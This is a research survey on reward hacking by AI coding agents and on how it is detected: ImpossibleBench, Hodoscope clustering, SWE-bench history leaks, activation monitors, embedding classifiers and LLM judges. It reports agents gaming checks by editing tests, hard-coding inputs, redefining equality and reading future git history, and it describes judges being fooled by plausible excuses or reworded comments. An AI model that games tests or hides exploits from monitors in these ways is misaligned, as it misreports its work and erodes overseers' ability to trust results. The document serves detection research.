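*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes tasks from existing coding benchmarks and changes the tests so that they contradict the task description. In the "one-off" version, a single test expects a wrong result, such as 3 where the correct answer is 2. In the "conflicting" version, the original test remains and a second one expects a different result for the same input. Agents are told to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop if they find a flawed test, so an agent that passes has broken the instructions. From SWE-bench, the benchmark keeps only tasks whose real fix fails the altered tests, which leaves 349 in each version.

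GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Agents cheated by editing the tests, writing special cases for the tested inputs, storing hidden information so that a function could return a different result the second time it received the same input, or redefining when two values are equal. When one test required an error code to equal two different strings, GPT-5 wrote a class whose objects count as equal to any string.

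Hodoscope compared 26,375 actions on unsolvable tasks with 6,966 actions by GPT-5 on the original, solvable tasks. After opening 12 actions, Zhong and colleagues found separate clusters for edited tests, special cases and hidden state. They list no cluster for redefined equality.

This was only partly a blind rediscovery. Hodoscope received no description of the cheating, but two of its three developers had also created ImpossibleBench and sorted the cheating into types, so they knew what a suspicious cluster would look like. The comparison was also unusually favourable because cheating was the only way to pass in one of the two groups. A developer looking for an unknown exploit would not have two such groups to compare. The benchmark is more useful for measuring speed, because any edit to a test file in it is certain to be an exploit.

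### Future versions in SWE-bench

The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1, an open coding model, first reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. According to AiCybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, they had used outdated software images that let the model read later versions of each project. After testing the model again in the official environment, they corrected the score to 76.2%, a difference of 26 of the 500 tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues found that single runs of other agents vary by about 1.5 percentage points. If the same is true here, the difference between two runs varies by about 2.1 points, so noise alone would rarely produce a drop of 5.2 points.

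Hodoscope compared 4,006 actions by IQuest-Coder with 7,853 by o3, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek. A cluster of `git log` commands stood out on the map, although it contained only 79 actions, or 2% of IQuest-Coder's total. Any evaluator with logs from several models could make this comparison, so this case is closer to a realistic search than the unsolvable tasks are.

Zhong and colleagues describe the conditions as blind but do not explain what the reviewers knew. IQuest-Coder's developers had publicly acknowledged the problem in January 2026. Zhong and colleagues also found the leak in Commit0, which worked the same way, so they already knew what a cluster of history lookups could mean when they examined the second of the two collections, whichever it was.

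Evaluators can prevent this exploit without having to detect it. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a setup that deletes all history after the date of the reported bug and blocks network access. The coding company Cursor replaces the history with a single version before the agent starts and restores the full history for scoring.

### The average for random reading

The benefit of a reading order depends on how soon a random order would have reached an exploit. Suppose that $K$ of $N$ actions are exploits and someone reads them all in random order. The exploits divide the other $N-K$ actions into $K+1$ stretches: one before the first exploit, one after the last, and one between each neighbouring pair. Some stretches may be empty, but by symmetry they all have the same average length, $(N-K)/(K+1)$. The first exploit comes immediately after the first stretch, so its average position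 is

$$\frac{N-K}{K+1} + 1 = \frac{N+1}{K+1}.$$

The formula agrees well with the measurements:

| Collection | Actions ($N$) | Exploit actions ($K$) | Formula | Measured, random order | Measured, Hodoscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 940 | 163 | 5.7 | 6 | 1 |
| ImpossibleBench | 26,375 | 297 | 88.5 | 91 | 4 |
| SWE-bench | 4,006 | 132 | 30.1 | 29 | 3 |

Zhong and colleagues repeated each measurement ten times, each on a random half of the actions. Halving both $N$ and $K$ barely changes the result (88.2 instead of 88.5 for ImpossibleBench), and the remaining differences are small enough to be chance. Hodoscope therefore reached the first exploit 6 to 23 times sooner than random reading.

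The number of actions a random reader must review also varies widely around the average. On ImpossibleBench, about half of random readers would find an exploit within 61 actions, but one in 20 would still not have found one after about 260. Hodoscope's result typically varied by only about one position between repetitions.

### Which parts of the method matter

Hodoscope's developers removed its parts one at a time to see what each contributes. They also tried cheaper models and an outlier ranking based on HDBSCAN. The table shows the average position of the first exploit over the ten repetitions, with the standard deviation where they reported it.

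| Method | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1 | 4 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 |
| Without the comparison group | 1 | 62 ± 72 | 4 ± 3 |
| Without any density information | 11 ± 8 | 149 ± 107 | 40 ± 30 |
| Without summaries | 3 ± 3 | 8 ± 7 | 31 ± 14 |
| Cheaper models | 2 ± 2 | 2 | 4 ± 1 |
| HDBSCAN outlier ranking | 4 ± 4 | 20 ± 24 | 87 ± 45 |
| Random order | 6 ± 1 | 91 ± 14 | 29 ± 4 |

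The comparison group mattered only on ImpossibleBench. On Commit0 and SWE-bench, a reviewer who started with the densest parts of the map found a history lookup almost as quickly as one who used the comparison group. On ImpossibleBench, edits to test files made up only 1.1% of the actions, and many ordinary activities were probably more common. The average of 62 varied so much between repetitions that it is hard to distinguish from the result of reading at random.

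Without density information, the program picks actions that lie far apart on the map. This was slower than random reading on all three collections. The likely reason is that an evenly spread selection takes about as many actions from a sparse region as from a crowded one of the same size, while random reading takes more from the crowded one. If the exploits lie close together, the spread-out selection will include fewer of them.

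Summaries made the largest difference on SWE-bench, where Hodoscope without them did no better than random reading. The cheaper models, GPT-4o-mini for summaries and an OpenAI embedding model, worked about as well as the defaults, though both date from 2024, before GPT-5 and IQuest-Coder. Apparently a model can describe a single action well enough without being as capable as the agent.

For the outlier ranking, Zhong and colleagues fitted HDBSCAN to the comparison group's actions, then ranked the actions of the group under study by how weakly they belonged to any of the resulting clusters, with the weakest first. On SWE-bench, even though Zhong and colleagues had used the known exploits to choose the best setting, the first history lookup came at position 87 on average, three times later than in random order.

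They explain that the ranking finds actions that are unusual for other models, but does not separate one-off actions from repeated ones. A coding agent probably runs many odd commands only once, and these can fill the top of the ranking. Hodoscope also takes into account how often the group under study repeats an action.

### Why a reinforced exploit forms a dense cluster

Reinforcement learning makes actions that earned reward more likely, so if a model discovers an exploit during training and the exploit keeps working, the model will use it increasingly often. Many exploits also work the same way on every task. For example, `git log` is the same command in every project, so summaries of its use are almost identical and lie close together. Honest actions such as reading a file also form dense clusters, but the comparison with other models removes most of that density.

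Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how quickly an exploit can spread. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on scores from a language-model judge and added a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as praising its own answer. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight training runs. In five of those six, the feature's incidence rose by at least 40% within 100 training steps after the exploit took hold.

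The slower run rewarded a rigid output format. The model produced this format only 66% of the time when asked to, compared with at least 95% for the other features, so an exploit that is hard to carry out may take longer to form a cluster. The starting point also varied, from step 68 to step 478, so logs from the wrong part of a training run may contain too few examples to cluster.

These experiments involved written answers, not the actions of coding agents, and nobody has shown that IQuest-Coder or GPT-5 acquired its habits this way. A model may also look up a project's history because it has learned that doing so is generally useful, without ever being rewarded for copying a solution.

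The density of a cluster also depends on how many different exploits a model uses. On the conflicting tasks in ImpossibleBench (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini), editing tests accounted for more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four kinds of exploit more than 14% of the time. If two models cheat equally often, the one that uses several methods will produce smaller clusters.

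### What the first hit leaves out

A fixed rule determined which actions counted as exploits in these measurements. On ImpossibleBench, the rule counted only edits to test files, so a reader might have noticed another exploit, such as a special case or a hidden variable, even earlier. On SWE-bench, it counted every `git log` or `git show` command, including any harmless ones. A reader may also overlook a history lookup at position 3, which the rule would always count.

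A reviewer who misses the first exploit may have to read many more actions to find another. The first 20 actions in Hodoscope's order contained on average 5.6 exploit actions on Commit0, but only 1.2 on ImpossibleBench and 1.3 on SWE-bench. In random order, the first 20 contained 3.3, 0.2 and 0.7 respectively. Hodoscope's advantage over random order is smaller for this count than for finding the first exploit, because it is designed to move on to other kinds of behaviour. A reviewer using the interactive map can compensate by opening the neighbours of any action that looks odd.

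The measurements also assume that the reader is already looking at the right group. Commit0 had 15 models, and the figure of 1 is for MiniMax-M2.5's list alone. A reader taking one action from each model in turn might need up to 15 actions to reach the same lookup. With five models on SWE-bench, a hit at position 3 in one list would come between the 11th and 15th action overall. Random reading would slow down in the same way, so Hodoscope would keep its relative advantage.

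The time it takes to find one exploit is also a poor guide to how long it takes to find the rest. The positions for ImpossibleBench refer only to edited test files. Zhong and colleagues needed 12 actions to see the different kinds of cheating there, but they were using their own tool on their own benchmark. No outside reviewers took part in any of the three cases, and they might well do worse, since the computer science students who studied image slices for Johnson and colleagues were wrong about a quarter of Domino's groups.

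Random reading is also a weak baseline. Both history exploits consist of easily recognised commands, so a table of how often each model uses each command might have revealed them, though the study did not test this. Such a table would be less useful for finding special cases in a program, which can take any form.

The most serious limitation, which the developers acknowledge, is that the method can miss very rare exploits. An exploit that occurs in only one run may not form a visible cluster. If all 79 `git log` commands were at the same point on the map, the density there would be 79 times that of a single exploit. The exploit would also be hard to distinguish from every other one-off command. Reading actions at random would not help much either, since a reviewer would have to read about 2,000 of the 4,006 actions, on average, to find a single exploit.

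The rarest exploit in the three tests made up 1.1% of actions, but Anthropic's transcript-by-transcript review of Claude Mythos Preview found a shortcut that succeeded in about 0.01% of training episodes.

### Time and cost

Each of the three case studies took less than ten minutes of human reading. For SWE-bench, an action and the computer's response together averaged about 11,000 characters, so three actions contain about 33,000 characters, and the 29 that someone reading at random would need contain about 320,000. In all three collections, the text up to the first exploit was less than 5% of the length of an average transcript.

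Still, random reading would not have taken very long in these cases. At 50 seconds per action (twelve actions in ten minutes), someone reading actions at random would reach the first exploit after about 5 minutes on Commit0, 24 minutes on SWE-bench and 76 minutes on ImpossibleBench. However, a single lookup in a random sample is easy to dismiss, while a cluster also shows that the model does it repeatedly and that other models rarely do.

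At small scale, the summaries cost more than the reading. They cost $35 for 11,855 actions, or about 0.3 cents per action, and the total rises in proportion to the number and length of the actions. A million similar actions would cost about $3,000. The cheaper models should reduce this considerably.

### Can a language model do the reading?

A language model could review far more actions than a person, provided that it recognised the exploits. Zhong and colleagues' main evidence against this is that Claude Opus 4.6 called a history lookup routine until they told it about the exploit. But they tried this only once, with one action, and did not show the model the whole run. Looking up a project's history is usually routine, so a person who saw only that action might have said the same.

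*Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) tested the problem more systematically. An agent has to check four orders against their delivery records, and its visible score is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. It can inflate the score by adding orders nobody asked for. If it has finished two of the four, adding and completing two extra orders raises the score from 50% to 67%, although half of the required work is still undone.

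Kezendirane wrote scripts that produced 25 runs with this exploit and asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to judge them. The model judged each run four times, with two sets of instructions and two levels of detail in the evidence. It flagged none of them, even when the instructions defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without real progress. Yet 82 of its 100 explanations mentioned the extra orders used in the exploit.

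A much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged all 25 runs and none of 25 honest failures when given the full log. But in every explanation it claimed that the agent had removed required orders from the list, which never happened. Someone who relied on these explanations would have tried to fix the wrong flaw. When the model was also given evidence about each change, it flagged 15 of the 25 honest failures too.

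The experiment used one artificial task, and Gemini ran with minimal reasoning, so a stronger model might recognise the exploit. The result still supports Hodoscope's division of work, in which the language model only describes actions and a person decides what they mean. Gemini mostly described the actions correctly, and if an agent padded its list often, descriptions like these would probably be enough to form a cluster.

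Agents can also mislead a judge by giving a plausible reason for what they do. In one ImpossibleBench task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to stop using outdated database settings, but the altered test required one. It wrote code that gave priority to the outdated setting and justified this as "backward compatibility". The judge, Claude Opus 4, accepted the excuse. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini found that this judge missed 35% to 43% of the cheating on the unsolvable tasks from SWE-bench. Each Hodoscope summary includes the apparent reason for an action and could repeat such an excuse, so a reviewer should open the original log before dismissing a cluster.

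Judges already help narrow down what people read. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open language models, describes an audit in which a judge with access to the correct solutions and test results reviewed 500 successful runs. It flagged 24 of them (4.8%), on 10 of the 89 tasks. In five, the agent had copied a repair from the project's public repository. A developer can check 24 runs by hand, but the number of flags does not show how many exploits the judge missed.

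Clusters can also supply examples for a judge's instructions. Zhong and colleagues spent less than ten minutes choosing six actions from the ImpossibleBench clusters and added them, with comments, to a prompt that already told the judge to look for cheating. They then compared four judges with and without the examples:

| Judge | AUC without examples | AUC with examples | Cheating caught without | Cheating caught with |
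|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.619 | 0.684 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 | 0.712 | 36% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.905 | 0.907 | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 0.967 | 0.926 | 86% | 58% |

The last two columns show the share of cheating runs that each judge caught when its threshold was set to flag 5% of honest runs. The examples helped the two weakest judges somewhat but made the strongest one much worse. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a strong judge already recognises the patterns in the examples, and that including them may draw its attention away from other patterns. They tried only one set of six examples, so a different set might have had a different effect.

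The strongest judge did best with only a general instruction to look for cheating and a warning that changing tests is never acceptable. A capable model can therefore do much of the reading when exploits are recognisable as cheating. The test does not show how it would handle an action that looks routine on its own, such as a history lookup.

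## Labelled exploits in coding agents and what grouping separates

Searching unlabelled runs shows how soon a reader finds an exploit, but not how many the reader misses. To count the misses, researchers need runs whose exploits are already labelled. Three studies from 2026 used labelled runs from coding agents. One grouped a model's internal states, another placed whole runs in an embedding space, and the third had language models judge several runs side by side.

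### A coding model's internal states in 12 groups

In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu studied a version of GPT-OSS-20B that had learned to hack its coding tests. Three flaws in the tests let the model return an object that counts as equal to anything, end the test process early with a success code, or alter the test report.

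Their method, Representational Effective Theory, uses a network called an encoder to compress the model's internal states up to token $t$ into 128 numbers, $z_t$. A second network $T$ predicts the next 128 numbers from the current ones. The two networks train together to minimise

$$\lVert T(z_t) - \bar{f}(h_{1:t+1}) \rVert_1,$$

where $h_{1:t+1}$ stands for the internal states up to the next token and $\bar{f}$ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder. The numbers should therefore retain whatever helps to predict where the model's reasoning is going. K-means sorted the tokens into 64 clusters, and merging similar clusters left 12 groups.

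Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared three encoders. One learned only from the prediction task. Another also learned from labels that marked hacking tokens, and a third from labels for hacking and for the type of exploit. For each encoder, they selected the groups in which more than half of the labelled tokens in a validation set were hacking. They then measured these groups on 553 other responses:

| Labels used to train the encoder | Share of all hacking tokens in the selected groups | Share of labelled tokens in these groups that were hacking |
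|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 72.0% |
| Hacking | 98.5% | 81.1% |
| Hacking and type of exploit | 96.9% | 87.1% |

About 8% of all labelled tokens in these responses were hacking, so even with the unlabelled encoder, a token from the selected groups was more than eight times as likely to be hacking as a random one. Hacking labels reduced the share of missed hacking tokens from 6.7% to 1.5%, but most of the separation was there without them.

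### Why "without labels" overstates the result

The unlabelled encoder's training data still included the exploits. Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained all three encoders on 1,035 texts that Claude Sonnet 5 had written for the purpose, which they ran through the original model to record its internal states. Of these texts, 534 carried out one of the three exploits, 247 considered one and rejected it, and 254 solved the problem without mentioning an exploit. The researchers who designed the instructions for writing these texts had also read responses from the model that hacked. The comparison does not include an encoder trained only on honest solutions, so it cannot show how well the method would separate an exploit nobody had thought to write about.

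Labels also identified the hacking groups, which a reviewer without labels would have had to recognise from excerpts. A language model named the groups from excerpts without seeing labels and called one "evaluation hacking", which is some evidence that this is possible. But that group came from the encoder trained with hacking labels.

The wording of the responses may also have helped. The model's instructions described all three flaws and told it not to use them, so its reasoning sometimes named the exploit ("Instead use hack: Always equal hack"). An agent that discovers a flaw by itself hasn't been given a name for it.

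Exploits were so common that a reader could easily have found one without the groups. The model hacked in 278 of the 553 responses, so someone reading whole responses in random order would reach their first hack at the second response on average. Ustaomeroglu and Qu acknowledge that they have not tested the unlabelled encoder as a monitor for reward hacking.

### Exploit code among ordinary answers

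The errors of the unlabelled encoder are more informative than its averages. One of its groups contained reasoning about how the tests would evaluate an answer, which included both plans for exploits and legitimate attempts to get the output format right. In one response, the model considered the formatting and then wrote an honest program that used the discriminant of a quadratic equation.

Code for the always-equal object had its own cluster, while code that ended the process early fell mostly into a cluster for writing out the final answer. The always-equal object requires a new class with unusual methods, but ending the process takes a single line, which may be why the encoder treated it like any other short answer. With labels for the type of exploit, the reasoning and code for ending the process moved into a separate cluster.

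The cluster for final answers also contained a program that ignored its input and always returned the same value. The labels did not cover this exploit because the labelling rules checked only for the three known patterns. In several responses that these rules classified as honest, the model had considered this shortcut. In one, for example, it wrote "maybe hack: return -1 always?"

The omission matters because when Ustaomeroglu and Qu used their monitor to steer the model away from hacking, the three known exploits disappeared from its answers, but some hard-coded answers remained. One program passed the recorded tests by counting how often they had called it and returning prepared strings in the right order. The 93.3% in the table therefore measures only how well the groups captured the three listed exploits. GPT-4's labels for reward-model outliers were similarly limited to the patterns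 in its instructions.

### Labels that do not depend on the text

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* avoids part of this problem by labelling exploits experimentally. In its maths and coding tasks, the prompt contained the correct answer in disguise, for example as a problem number. The researchers then replaced this hint with a wrong one. If the model's answer changed from right to wrong, they labelled the original response as a hack. The label therefore depends on what the model used, regardless of how it described its reasoning.

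Strong language models took the place of the expert who inspects the method's two clusters, and read the 16 responses nearest to each centroid. On the coding tasks, this identified hacks with an F1 score of around 80%, while a language model judge that read each response separately reached about 10%. On logic puzzles, where another language model supplied the labels, the scores were roughly 80% and 40%. The judge for the coding tasks was Qwen2.5-32B, which is weak by current standards, so a newer model would probably narrow the gap. Still, the result suggests that grouping can separate exploits that leave little trace in the text, though it requires reading 32 responses.

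The method worked less well once more than 90% of the responses were hacks, because k-means tends to split data into groups of similar size. The published scores come mainly from the stage of training when hacking was present but not yet dominant.

### An embedding trained on outcomes

Most reviewers of agent logs have only the text. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) assembled a large labelled collection of such logs. They instructed three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) to pass the checks on 331 computer terminal tasks without solving the tasks as intended, which produced 3,632 runs with confirmed hacks. For comparison, the collection also includes 2,352 runs in which the agents received no such instruction and solved the task as intended.

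Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a small encoder on these logs that turns each run into a single point. The training used three yes-or-no facts about each run: whether it earned the reward, whether it was a hack, and whether the agent had been told to hack. If $R_i$ is the list of these facts for run $\tau_i$, written as zeros and ones, the encoder $f$ minimises the average over pairs of

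$$\left( \lVert f(\tau_i) - f(\tau_j) \rVert - \tfrac{2}{3} \lVert R_i - R_j \rVert_1 \right)^2.$$

The distance between two runs should thus reflect how many of the three facts differ. A hacked run has the list (1, 1, 1) and an ordinary honest run has (1, 0, 0). They differ in two places, so the target distance is 4/3. A run in which the agent was told to hack but solved the task properly has the list (1, 0, 1), so its target distance from the hacked run is only 2/3.

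Unlike the embeddings used to search for unknown exploits, this one was trained partly on hack labels. Belenky and colleagues used the labels again to fit a linear classifier to the embedding. On 690 runs from tasks left out of the encoder's training, the classifier had an AUC of 0.947. With the threshold set to flag 5% of the runs without hacks, it detected 83% of the hacks.

Belenky and colleagues compared the classifier with GPT-5.4, which they gave the logs and the dataset's prompt. They tested both on 442 of the runs, leaving out those in which an agent had been told to hack but was not recorded as having done so. GPT-5.4 had an AUC of 0.951 and caught 71% of the hacks, while the classifier had an AUC of 0.965 and caught 91%. The researchers estimate that the classifier costs around a ten-thousandth as much per run. A developer who already has thousands of labelled hacks could therefore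 screen new runs for similar ones very cheaply.

### Behaviour or wording

The encoder reads the agent's comments on its own work as well as its commands. To find out which it relied on, Belenky and colleagues removed the comments and kept the task description, the commands and the terminal output. They tested the original encoder on these logs, then trained a new one on logs without comments. Bercovich and colleagues had run a similar test with GPT-5.4 as the judge, so the effects can be compared:

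| Detector | Agent's comments | AUC | Hacks caught when 5% of other runs are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 judge | Original | 0.968 | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 judge | Reworded to hide the hacking | 0.947 | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 judge | Removed | 0.917 | 44% |
| Encoder | Reworded to hide the hacking | 0.947 | 83% |
| Encoder | Removed for the test only | 0.621 | 9% |
| Encoder | Removed for training and test | 0.763 | 23% |

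The encoder and the judge were tested on somewhat different sets of runs, so small differences between their results mean little. The encoder's large drop shows that its embedding mostly captured what agents wrote about their actions. Training without comments recovered some of the loss, so the commands contain a usable signal. The judge's result suggests that the commands contain considerably more of it than this encoder extracted. The encoder has only 14 million parameters, and Belenky and colleagues trained it on a laptop.

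The way the dataset was made is another reason to suspect that wording affected the encoder's score. The original logs of the hacked runs included the instruction to hack, and a classifier that only counted words in the first two actions identified these runs with an AUC of about 0.97. Bercovich and colleagues therefore removed the instruction and had a language model reword the agents' comments. Belenky and colleagues found that 1,246 of the 3,632 reworded logs still mentioned the instruction, and discarded them. But only the hacked runs seem to have been reworded, so the encoder could have learned to recognise the rewording model's style. That would raise its score even if it had learned nothing about hacking.

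Belenky and colleagues directly tested how wording affects the classifier, using 30 hacked runs it had caught. They had another language model rewrite the comments in neutral technical language without changing the commands. The classifier still caught 23 of the 30, but its average estimated probability of a hack fell from 0.89 to 0.62. This is compatible with an encoder that uses both the commands and the comments.

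The GPT-5.4 judge may also react to talk of hacking. On a scale from 0 to 1, its median suspicion score was 0.94 for runs in which the agent was told to hack but no successful hack was recorded, and 0.05 for ordinary honest runs. Belenky and colleagues treat these agents as having refused, and excluded their runs from the comparison because the judge was responding to a real adversarial context. However, about half of these runs earned no reward, so some may be failed exploits. If so, the judge's high scores were justified for those runs and the labels are misleading.

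Relying on comments is a weakness in practice because agents don't always explain their exploits. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents that use tools, 72% of exploits by models with visible reasoning came with an explicit rationale, so a method that depends on such statements would miss the other 28%. Rationales can also sound innocent. One agent opened a folder of metadata because it expected to find precomputed summaries there, which would be quicker than searching hundreds of megabytes of logs. A text embedding could easily place this next to an honest attempt to save time.

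### Clusters that did not match the hacks

Belenky and colleagues originally hoped that types of exploit would emerge from the data. They trained an encoder on the three facts about each run, clustered the embeddings with HDBSCAN and had a language model name the clusters. They added these names to the training signal and repeated the process. Three rounds produced four names, including "fabricate-verifier-outputs" and "straightforward-task-completion".

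The clusters hardly matched the hack labels, although their names suggested a sensible division into hacks and honest work. Their adjusted mutual information with the labels was 0.054, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 means identical groupings. If the method had worked, it could still have scored below 1 by putting different exploits in separate clusters, but it would not have scored so close to 0. Belenky and colleagues concluded that the names reflected the instructions given to the language model more than they reflected the runs.

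Judging clusters by their names is risky, since a reviewer who saw only these four names would have had little reason to doubt them. The experiments are weaker evidence about HDBSCAN itself, because the training also went wrong and the embedding may have contained little structure to find. Belenky and colleagues don't report clustering the final, successful embedding. The linear classifier's good result can't replace that test, because the classifier receives the labels and can find a direction that a clustering algorithm might miss.

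### Judging one run or several

Reading several runs together is another way to compare them without an embedding, and it helped the language models that Deshpande and colleagues tested. Their benchmark, TRACE, contains 517 coding conversations between a user and an agent, 268 with hacks and 249 without. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the conversations, and three software engineers checked whether they were realistic and whether they contained a hack.

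The models judged each run either alone or in a group of five or ten. Deshpande and colleagues call these groups clusters, but they drew them at random instead of grouping similar runs. The best model, GPT-5.2, improved from 45% on single runs to 63% in groups. Claude Opus 4.5 improved by 34 percentage points from single runs to groups of ten.

These percentages are easy to misread as the share of hacks that the model caught, and Deshpande and colleagues sometimes describe them that way. By their own definition, the score is the average of two F1 scores, one for recognising hacks and one for recognising honest runs. Suppose a judge never flags an honest run and catches a share $r$ of the hacks. With 268 hacks and 249 honest runs, its score is

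$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2r}{1+r} + \frac{498}{498 + 268(1-r)}\right).$$

Such a judge would score 45% by catching only 12% of the hacks, and 63% by catching 35%. GPT-5.2 may have raised some false alarms, in which case it caught more hacks than this. Flipping a coin for each run would score about 50%, which is better than the single-run result. On single runs, Claude Opus 4.5 came close to the judge in this example, raising no false alarms but missing most of the hacks.

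Groups could help for several reasons. Honest runs may show the model what normal work looks like, and the models got better at naming the type of hack as the share of honest runs in a group rose from 25% to 90%. But the published instructions ask the model to compare several runs and "identify outliers". If Deshpande and colleagues used the same instructions for single runs, the model had nothing to compare, and part of the improvement may come from giving it input that fit the instructions. A cautious model may also flag more runs because a group seems likely to contain a hack.

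Most of the improvement in naming the hack came from increasing the group from one run to five, and ten runs added little more. Larger groups would not have fit in the 200,000-token context windows of several of the models. A typical research run in Li and colleagues' collection has over a million characters and would probably have exceeded that limit by itself. Comparing whole runs therefore works best when the runs are short or someone condenses the logs first. Like Hodoscope's comparison between groups, it also has little difference to detect once nearly every run contains the exploit.

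### Exploits that resemble honest work

TRACE also shows which exploits are hardest for the models to identify. The models usually named the type correctly when an agent had changed the tests, written code for particular test inputs or implemented only the parts that the tests covered. Scores for these types ranged from about 0.6 to 0.95. Scores were between 0 and 0.4 for leaked information, misuse of tools and cosmetic changes such as excessive comments.

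Tests are supposed to stay unchanged, so any edit to one stands out. Reading a file or searching the web is ordinary work, and whether it is an exploit depends on what the agent finds and how it uses it. The judge that described a history lookup as routine mistook an exploit for ordinary work. Deshpande and colleagues also found that judges often dismissed a crude solution as poor engineering. In a plain-language summary for the ICML conference, the researchers add that a careless user or an agent's false assurances can sway a judge.

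Some of the difficult types are also debatable. The conversations are synthetic, so no agent earned a reward in them, and excessive comments are an exploit only if somebody rewards long or well-documented code. A model's failure to flag them may only reflect a different interpretation of what the designers wanted.

Terminal Wrench points to similar difficulties in real runs. When the agents' comments no longer revealed the hacking, the judge's AUC fell most for two types of exploit: overly simple methods that happened to pass, and solutions that met the letter of the task but not its purpose. The encoder trained without comments caught agents that searched for files with names like "check" or "verify". The hacks it missed consisted mostly of listing, opening and searching files, which honest agents also do constantly.

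In long research runs, reading the whole log may not be enough to spot an exploit without knowledge of the task. One exploit that Li and colleagues describe returned meaningless text during a speed test, which raised a language model's measured speed from 844 to 1,238 tokens per second. In another, the agent used its knowledge that all classes were equally common in the test set to adjust a classifier's predictions, with commands that look like normal calibration. Claude Opus 5, the best judge on these runs, found on average 73% of the hacking commands in a run, and 70% of the commands it flagged were hacking. All but one of the other judges had a combined score below 53 out of 100.

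These figures may still be too optimistic. Li and colleagues used a language model to screen for hacks that agents had committed unprompted, and people then checked the hacks it flagged. Any hack the model did not flag never entered the benchmark. Labels like these can be used to count some of a method's misses, but not those it shares with the people and models that supplied the labels.

How the labels define a hack also matters. *hacktrace* (2026) contains 173,561 labelled coding runs. At first, a language model judged only solutions that were long enough and had either passed or changed the visible tests. When it later judged the runs that this screen had skipped, it found another 8,413 that contained cheating. If a clustering method groups such failed attempts with successful exploits, labels based on success would count this as an error, although a reviewer looking for the exploit would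 want them grouped together.

For exploits that look like honest work, information from outside the log, such as the response to a deliberately wrong hint or the grader's records in *BenchShield*, may help more than better grouping. In TRACE-like conversations or ordinary agent logs, two runs can contain nearly the same commands and comments even though only one exploits a flaw, so clustering the logs alone can't reliably separate them.
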